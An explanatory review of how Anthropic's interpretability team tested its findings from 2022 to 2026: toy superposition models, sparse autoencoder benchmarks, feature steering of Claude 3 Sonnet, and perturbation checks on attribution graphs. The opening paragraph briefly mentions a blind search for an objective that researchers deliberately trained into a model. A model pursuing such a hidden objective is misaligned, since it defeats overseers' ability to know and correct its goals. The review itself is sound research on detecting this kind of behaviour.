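# How Anthropic's interpretability team has tested its own findings, 2022 to 2026

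## The missing answer key, and small networks whose features are known

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their answers. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, interpret them, and try to work out how they combine to produce an output. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, has a team that does this work and has published tests of its own findings since 2022. The team has studied small networks whose contents it knew beforehand, changed the activations of language models to observe the effects, compared diagrams of a model's computation with the model itself, and run a blind search for an objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model.

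A language model comes with no answer key. Its internal code is produced by training, not written by a programmer, and nobody has a list of what it contains. Researchers therefore lack ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the method under test. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the label "Arabic script" to a pattern they found in a small language model. The label fits, since the pattern appears on Arabic text, but the pattern might mark something a little different from Arabic script, or it might partly be a product of the method that found it.

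The pattern in question is a direction in the space of activations, which means a fixed mixture of many neurons in set proportions. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the same small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. (A layer of 512 neurons has 512 dimensions.)

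To pull features back out of superposition, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ bias + Σᵢ (strength of feature i) × (direction of feature i)

The autoencoder learns more directions than there are neurons, and for each input it computes how strongly each direction is present. Its training has two aims: the directions, scaled by their strengths, should add up to a close match of the original activation, and only a few of the strengths should be nonzero. Neither aim takes into account what a direction means or what the rest of the model does with the activation. Someone labels a direction afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

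Researchers can then change a feature's strength and see what happens. In ablation, they set the strength to zero and record how the output changes. In steering, they hold it at a chosen high or low value while the model runs. These interventions help show what a direction does, but they don't produce a list of true features to check the autoencoder's list against.

### Choosing the features in advance

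Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around the problem by making up the features themselves. Each input to their networks is a list of n numbers, x, and each number counts as one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which sets how heavily errors on it count in training. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then restore them:

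h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), or in one line x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of learned weights in which each column is one feature's direction in the compressed space. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For comparison, the team trained a linear model that is identical except that it has no ReLU.

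With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear model stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present, but as the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. In another run, with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the model stored two features when the data was dense, four at 80% sparsity and all five at 90%.

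Storing one more feature reduces the error on that feature, but once the directions overlap, each feature also interferes with the readings of the others. In a linear model, this interference always adds at least as much error as storing the extra feature removes. With a ReLU, storing the extra feature can reduce the total error, because the ReLU removes any interference that comes out negative.

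The smallest case compresses two features into one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The compressed value h is then the first feature minus the second. The frequencies below assume that each feature is 1 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, independently of the other.

| Input | h | Before the ReLU | Output | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 90.25% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 4.75% |
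| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 4.75% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.25% |

The network recovers three of the four inputs perfectly. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the result looks like an empty input. That happens on one input in 400. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the same arrangement for a general probability p. The expected total squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that keeps one feature and always reports the other as absent. At p = 5%, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. They also show that the best possible linear readout of h captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, so the ReLU is essential to this result. With graded values, an input of (0.8, 0.3) comes back as (0.5,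 0), so one feature shrinks and the other vanishes.

Elhage and colleagues then varied the importance of the second feature and the sparsity of both, training ten networks at each setting. The networks either ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition, or used the whole dimension for it. The switch between these outcomes looked sudden, and the team called it a phase change. A simplified calculation comparing the losses of W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] also showed sudden switches, because the best arrangement jumps when one loss curve crosses another. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without offsets exactly and found that some of the transitions are smooth. He also found that when features are common and both matter, the best solution can be to give them nearly the same direction and confuse them. In larger toy networks the stored directions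 formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons, which the team suspected were at least partly a quirk of the set-up.

### What the known features made possible

The claim that a language model's neurons are mixing several features is an interpretation. Experimenters can check the same claim in the toy network because they supplied the features and can read each one's direction from the columns of W. Elhage and colleagues could therefore call superposition the "ground truth" of the toy model, rather than just "a useful post-hoc interpretation."

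It also made the result easy for outsiders to check. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced parts of it, and Redwood added that the phase diagram looks quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner have since proved upper and lower bounds on the loss for a family of such networks in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026). The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

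Even in these small networks, a careless reading of the results can be wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a re-run that included networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature can have its own dimension and none need to overlap. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to be in superposition, because the networks were under-trained. The mistake was noticed only because the right answer was obvious in advance, and there is no such case for a language model.

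Anthropic's team used toy models mainly to test its tools. When it began training sparse autoencoders, it could not find a single satisfactory number for measuring whether one was working. Low reconstruction error was not enough to show this, and judging by eye whether features made sense was slow and sometimes misleading. Bricken and colleagues list toy models with known features among the checks they used instead, and call them "crucial to our early progress". Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, had already made a synthetic dataset from invented features and found that a simple sparse autoencoder learned directions almost identical to the true ones. Their first attempt on a real small language model was inconclusive.

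An even smaller toy model helped end the team's attempts to train networks that never use superposition. This would have been cleaner than using sparse autoencoders, which separate the features of an ordinary network after it has been trained. In the 2022 toy models, a penalty on the activations was enough to prevent superposition, though it made them somewhat less accurate. The team spent a long time trying to do the same for language models, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

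Bricken and colleagues' explanation uses one neuron and four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each determines a different next word. The neuron can only be on or off.

- If it fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise it has to guess among three words, at a cost of ln 3 under cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
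- If it fires on A and B together, the model always has to guess between two words. The average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The neuron that mixes two features performs better, even without superposition. Because of this reasoning and the failed experiments, the team concluded that changes to architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic (one feature per neuron), and turned to sparse autoencoders.

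This argument depends heavily on the choice of loss. Under squared error, which the 2022 toy models used, the two arrangements tie at exactly one half, so the problem did not appear in them. Those models had known features and a faithful account of how they worked, but they were still a poor guide to language models on this point because they used a different loss, a detail that had seemed harmless.

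### How far the results carry over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their small ones. They thought that superposition itself would probably carry over but that the geometric shapes might not. The deeper difficulty is that much of what researchers would like to establish is built into the synthetic data: features exist, they are separate numbers, they are sparse, and in most of the experiments they occur independently. Training a network on such data can show that superposition arises under these conditions, but not that the conditions hold for a language model processing text.

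Some evidence on the assumptions comes from a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. It had seemed to track the board without storing it along directions, because linear readouts could not recover which squares were black and which were white. Chris Olah, one of the 2022 authors, suggested that the network might be using different features. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, then found that it does store the board linearly, as "my colour" and "opponent's colour". The idea that features are directions had led to a risky prediction, which turned out to be correct. The episode is also a reason to be careful with labels, because the first researchers had been looking for a sensible feature that the network did not use.

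The more practical worry is that sparse autoencoders may fail to recover true features when the problem is harder than in the early toy tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that earlier synthetic tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. Their own test used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave the autoencoders both of those counts, which nobody knows for a language model. They counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 is a perfect match).

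The TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a close relative that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, recovered 3 out of 3,200, and two other designs did about as badly. Yet these three still explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would have taken as a fair sign of success. When some features were common and others very rare, as seems likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this case.

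The TopK result with equally common features shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the true features, so the other results can't be explained by an impossible task. The three other designs, all widely used, found different directions that still reconstructed the activations tolerably well. Anthropic's 2023 study used none of these four designs, so the percentages don't directly measure the accuracy of its features. They do weaken any inference that features are true because they reconstruct activations well.

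Korznikov and colleagues also ran a companion experiment on a real language model, Google's Gemma 2. They trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. A second language model then described each feature and tried to predict from the description when the feature would be active. Features from the constrained autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. A label like "Arabic script" can evidently be accurate about when a direction is active even if training didn't discover that direction.

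Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of the features tend to occur together, and some are special cases of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". They scored how well each learned feature detected its nearest true feature using F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best autoencoder design averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so again the activations contained more than the autoencoders extracted. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave these autoencoders room for only 4,096 features, because they expect that autoencoders for language models are always too small as well.

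Averaging 7%, 43%, 99.9% and 0.88 into a general success rate would be a mistake because, as Shi and colleagues stress, the figures come from different data, designs and rules for what counts as a match. In every case the data was built to fit the theory behind sparse autoencoders, yet most of the designs still missed a good deal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore conclude that failures on language models may be due to the autoencoders rather than the theory of features.

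Known features can also show that a benchmark is unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the standard scores that researchers use to rank autoencoders on language models, and recommended dropping two. One of the two is supposed to measure how well removing selected features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Chanin tested this score on a perfect autoencoder, which returned the true values of 4,096 synthetic features. The perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 autoencoders that learned their features from data.

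All these tests assume that a feature is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) relaxes that assumption by using synthetic features shaped like circles, spheres and spirals, each spread over several dimensions. Autoencoders captured the space such a feature occupies only within a certain range of sparsity, though outside that range one could still reconstruct the shape afterwards from groups of learned directions. How many of a language model's features are like this is an open question. A realistic test would also need the right number of features, strength of correlations and depth of hierarchy, but nobody knows these for any language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose them.

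## Intervening on features in language models

Even without ground truth, researchers can test a feature's label by measuring how the feature affects the language model's output. They don't use this effect to train the autoencoder or choose the label, so it can serve as an independent check. For example, they can turn up a feature labelled "Arabic script" and check whether Arabic characters become more likely, which would support the label.

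Activations carry a lot of structure from the text itself. Bricken and colleagues point out that a learned feature could therefore reflect a pattern in the data that the network never uses. Researchers can rule this out by changing the feature and watching the output, but not by studying where the feature is active.

### The Arabic script feature

Bricken and colleagues worked with a very small language model. It had one MLP layer, the part of the model that contains its neurons, and their main autoencoder extracted 4,096 features from that layer's 512 neurons. To test the label "Arabic script", they wrote a program that scores any string of text, s, without looking at the model:

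score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

The score is positive if the string is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. The team could compute it easily because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard character set.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the script score was 0.74, which reflects both false alarms and misses.

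The team then calculated directly from the weights which tokens the feature promotes. They could do this because, in a model with only one layer, a feature's effect on the next token is close to linear. The most strongly promoted tokens were Arabic characters and pieces of them. Ablating the feature on real text confirmed this. The model predicted Arabic tokens less well, and its predictions improved only for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The team also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model switched to Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

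The team also checked that the autoencoder had not just picked out a neuron that already responded specifically to Arabic. Only one neuron had any Arabic in the 20 texts that activated it most, and only one of those texts contained it. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

For the last test, the team trained a second model on the same data from a different random seed, then trained a new autoencoder on that model. One of the new features had a correlation of 0.91 with the original. The feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though it could still come from the shared data or method. The two features' effects on individual tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both promoted Arabic tokens, but they also had small and apparently random effects on thousands of other tokens, which the team attributed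 to interference between overlapping features.

Three other features went through much the same tests:

| Feature | Correlation with a programmed score | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (binary data written as text) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A correlation in the middle column can be low even when the label is right. The base64 score, for example, is also high for hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

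### How typical these features are

Bricken and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the four features because a program can easily recognise what they respond to. For the other features they relied on ratings. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated intervals of weak and strong activation separately, because many neurons look coherent if you look only at the texts that activate them most. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant roughly that a feature was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater on the team and a fairly small sample.

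An automated test followed the reasoning of the Arabic example more closely. Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from the text on which it was active. Using only this explanation, Claude then judged whether the feature would promote a given token. The feature strongly promoted half of the tokens and the other half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, so the explanations evidently help to predict effects on the output.

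The team also measured how much of the layer's work the features preserved. They replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the damage with that from setting the whole layer to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with layer at zero − normal loss)

The result was 79%, and an autoencoder with 131,072 features reached 94.5%. These figures don't show whether the labels are right. Bricken and colleagues warn that the missing part may be a long tail of rare features, in which case each further percentage point would take many more features.

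As another control, the team tested whether interesting features might come from the text alone. They shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

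Later work on larger models found a much smaller contrast. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several ways and trained autoencoders on the results. A separate language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge whether each feature was active on highlighted tokens. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when each token's input was new random noise every time the token appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits the 2023 result.

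The explanation may be that language is sparse before any network processes it. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer with random weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, with the same z. An autoencoder could recover these directions, and someone could label them accurately, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

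One difference between the trained and random networks was that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained networks but stayed close to single tokens in random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore allow that autoencoders may find something real in trained models, but they object to average scores for how well a description predicts a feature's activity. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random values. Neither result undermines the ablation and steering of the Arabic feature, because a random network has no sensible predictions for a feature to improve. But both results mean that the argument depends more on such interventions.

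### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. To steer, they split each activation into two parts:

activation = autoencoder's reconstruction + error

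In "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), the team changed one feature in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations at every token, added the reconstruction error back unaltered, and let the rest of the model run. Keeping the error preserves what the autoencoder missed, which could be up to 35% of the variance, since the team reports only that the reconstructions explained at least 65%.

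One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team held this feature at 10 times its maximum observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version of the steered model online for 24 hours as "Golden Gate Claude". When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration made the effect of steering easy to see, but it provided little evidence about how the model uses the feature in ordinary text.

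Two features found in computer code allowed more exacting tests. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other errors, such as division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model a correct program and held the feature at 3 times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message. When they gave it a faulty program and held the feature at −5 times its maximum, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. After a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, though the team notes that this result was sensitive to the prompt's details.

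The second feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The team held it at 5 times its maximum activation while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3 and described the function as returning the sum. This is much stronger evidence than a change of topic because the label "addition" predicted a specific wrong answer on code where the feature would not normally be active.

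Templeton and colleagues also studied which features mattered to an unsteered answer. They asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared the model's score for "Sacramento" with its score for "Albany". Ablating every active feature in turn gives the full effect of each one but is slow. Attribution is a faster estimate:

attribution of feature i = (strength of i) × (direction of i · g)

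Here g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which measures how the difference responds to a tiny change in each part of the activation. On this prompt and one other, attribution correlated at about 0.8 with the measured effect of ablation. The correlation between a feature's strength and its ablation effect was only 0.12.

The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so a researcher looking at just the most active features would probably have missed it. When the question was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, ablating the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate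 steps with the same analysis.

The paper acknowledges that there was no gold standard for the quality of a set of features, so the team used the autoencoder's training loss as a stand-in. Sensitivity, or how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present, was also hard to test. A program can find all the Arabic in a dataset, but nobody has an unbiased collection of every text that involves a concept like deception.

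Many features were also missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Concepts that appeared more often in the data were much more likely to have a feature. The team estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion working features. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them worked, and the rest were never active in a large sample. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

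### Extreme values and side effects

The Arabic experiment kept the feature at or below its highest observed value, but most of the Claude 3 Sonnet examples used values several times the observed maximum, or negative values, which never occur naturally. The model may behave strangely in states it never normally reaches, and that behaviour may not show what the feature usually does. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that interesting results typically required values outside the normal range. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would be active together in ordinary text.

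Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by steering groups of related features. The specific wrong answer on the addition task is harder to explain as general disruption. Ablation also avoids unnaturally high values, and researchers can make even gentler changes. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that partly suppressing features in two language models gave more precise control over concepts than partly suppressing neurons.

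Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering. The researchers chose 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and political views, and steered each at nine settings between −20 and 20. They measured the effects with two tests of general ability, a test covering nine kinds of social bias, and questions about abortion and immigration. Steering any of the 29 features between −5 and 5 did relatively little damage to general ability, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The study refers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for its steering procedure, so the two papers presumably use the same units. If they do, setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 would be well outside the −5 to 5 range.

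Some features had the effects their labels suggested. Moving a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A "gender bias awareness" feature increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Two features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. Setting the multiple-perspectives feature to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

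Anthropic concluded that the text on which a feature is active doesn't always predict what the feature will do. For example, the label "gender bias awareness" doesn't indicate whether steering will make answers more or less biased. Some side effects of steering may reflect real associations in the model, since people who write against abortion may also tend to write against immigration, so a label could be accurate even when the effect is broad. In preliminary experiments, instructions in the prompt had comparable side effects, so the problem may not be limited to features. The measurements were noisy, with only 10 sampled answers per question, and covered 29 features out of millions.

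### Comparisons with simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether a simpler method could steer the model as well as features did, using seven features that had already steered it successfully. For each concept, they built a direction without the autoencoder by taking the average activation on a few texts with the concept and subtracting the average on texts without it. This direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases, but in the other five only the feature worked. The comparison favoured the features because it included only cases where they had succeeded, and the team expected that the simpler method might catch up if it had more examples.

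In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 500 sampled concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from existing labels of autoencoder features, and the simpler methods had 144 example texts for each concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one gave a zero overall. The benchmark also scored how well each method detected a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

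| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Feature with its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Feature chosen using the example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The low rank of the autoencoder features matters most to people who want to control a model, since a feature can have the effect its label predicts and still be a weaker tool than a prompt. But the features' score of 0.165 out of 2 is also low in absolute terms, which suggests that steering a typical labelled feature often fails to produce a good answer containing the concept. The last row is more worrying for the logic of these tests. When Wu and colleagues chose features by their activity on the example texts, detection improved greatly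 but steering did not, so knowing accurately where a feature is active was not enough to find one that produces the concept.

Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to the labels, which were written by a language model and tended to describe single tokens rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up by using human labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They also filtered the features using a separate estimate of how well each would steer, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, but prompting was still better.

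Jørgensen and Hansen partly answer *AxBench*. They report that the features they selected by activity alone were "surprisingly causal" of their labels, which supports the inference that Bricken and colleagues made from the Arabic example. But they kept only the best matches, so their result shows what well-chosen features can do, and *AxBench* remains the better guide to features with ordinary automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because the models were trained to follow instructions.

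## Perturbation checks on attribution graphs

Steering and ablation can show that a "California" feature affects an answer, but not the steps by which it does so. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew these steps as an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

An attribution graph needs its own kind of check because it describes the language model only indirectly, through a replacement model in which learned features stand in for part of the original. The replacement can give the same answers as the original by different means, so a graph could be accurate about the replacement and wrong about the original.

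### From the transcoder to the graph

For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, MLP layers process it within each token, and both add their results to the stream. A cross-layer transcoder is a network of sparse features that imitates the MLP layers. Its features at layer k read the stream at that layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

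imitated output of MLP layer ℓ = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of (feature strengths at layer k) × (their directions for layer ℓ)

A transcoder is trained with the same aims as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. Because it models the layer's computation, it can be wrong about how that computation works.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Replacing a model's MLP layers with these features produces the replacement model. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The team excluded the easiest cases by keeping only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even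 so, the gap is large, and errors in one layer carry over into the next.

To study a particular prompt, the team corrects the replacement model. They add a constant to each imitated MLP output to make up its difference from the true one. They also keep the original model's values for the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others, and for the factors that rescale the stream. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence of a shared mechanism. The important test is whether the two models still agree after a perturbation. The team calls the degree of this agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

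With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error constants. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph:

weight of the arrow from s to t = (strength of s) × (change in t's input per unit of s)

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the less influential parts, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". The error constants stay in the graph as uninterpretable nodes.

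### Changing the original model

Researchers run the check in the original model. They choose a group of features and a range of layers, and change the features' strengths, often to the opposite of their original values. They calculate what the MLP layers in that range would output with this change, and hold the outputs at those values. Later MLP layers respond normally, but all attention patterns stay as they were before the change. The researchers then compare the graph with the change's effects on other features and on the model's output.

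Holding so much fixed makes part of the test almost certain to pass. Suppose feature A has a strength of 2 and adds 0.5 to feature B's input per unit of strength, so the arrow from A to B has a weight of 1. If nothing between them can react, changing A to −2 lowers B's input by 2. This is the same arithmetic that produced the arrow's weight. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct connections, and are certain to do so when the patched range ends at the layer where B takes its input from the residual stream.

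Effects further along the chain are more informative. If A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely, suppressing A automatically lowers B, but the effects on C and the word are not automatic. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore treat effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

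### Addition, capitals and rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95. In one pathway of the graph, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup" feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other pathways handle the rough size of the numbers and lead to features for a sum of about 92. The last digit and the rough sum combine to give 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "ends in 6" features, the ones-digit pathway weakened, the magnitude pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. The 8 is also the last digit of 9 + 9. But when the team reversed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the features for rough size weakened the magnitude pathway and left the last digit unchanged.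 The experiments support two largely separate pathways, but the graph doesn't explain the exact wrong digits.

The team could also check labels thoroughly for addition, because they could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found several mistakes this way. For example, they had mislabeled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5, because they had relied on text examples alone. They expect labels to be less accurate in areas like refusals, where they can't plot every case.

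Lindsey and colleagues tested a chain of facts with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The team suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step. The swap produced the capital expected from the graph, and the answer depends on later layers that the experiment didn't fix.

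To test a finding about rhyming, the team intervened at different positions in the text as a control. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The team had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, but the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. When the team suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

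Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of perturbations, so they couldn't fit the labels and groups to the results. However, they didn't register their hypotheses in advance or use blinded comparisons. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present the published cases as successes from a biased sample.

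### Measurements beyond the case studies

*Circuit Tracing* also includes broader tests. On 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each downstream feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, so the graph was fairly good at separating strong effects from weak ones. The calculation ignored whether effects were positive or negative, and presumably included some pairs of features within the patched layers, where agreement is close to automatic.

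In a stricter test, the team made the same perturbation in the original 18-layer model and in its corrected replacement, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even with the best possible scaling, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the squared change unexplained, so most of this early error seems to come from differences in direction rather than size.

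The changes in the two models gradually diverged in direction over later layers and could differ greatly in size, perhaps because the replacement keeps its rescaling factors fixed. Larger transcoders reconstructed the original's activations better, but they were, if anything, slightly less faithful in direction and considerably worse in size. Good reconstruction is evidently a poor guide to faithfulness, as it was to true features in the synthetic tests.

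The case studies could succeed despite this decay because they required much less precision. Ameisen and colleagues write that they typically perturbed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They chose the perturbation strengths partly by trial and error, and setting features to zero was often too weak to change the answer.

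These choices make an effect easier to find, and the reported effects are probably larger than a typical choice of layers would give. But the choices don't easily explain why swapping in California produces "Sacramento" in particular. The experiments therefore support broad claims, such as the claim that the model uses a Texas step, much better than they support individual arrows. The team likewise concludes that its descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

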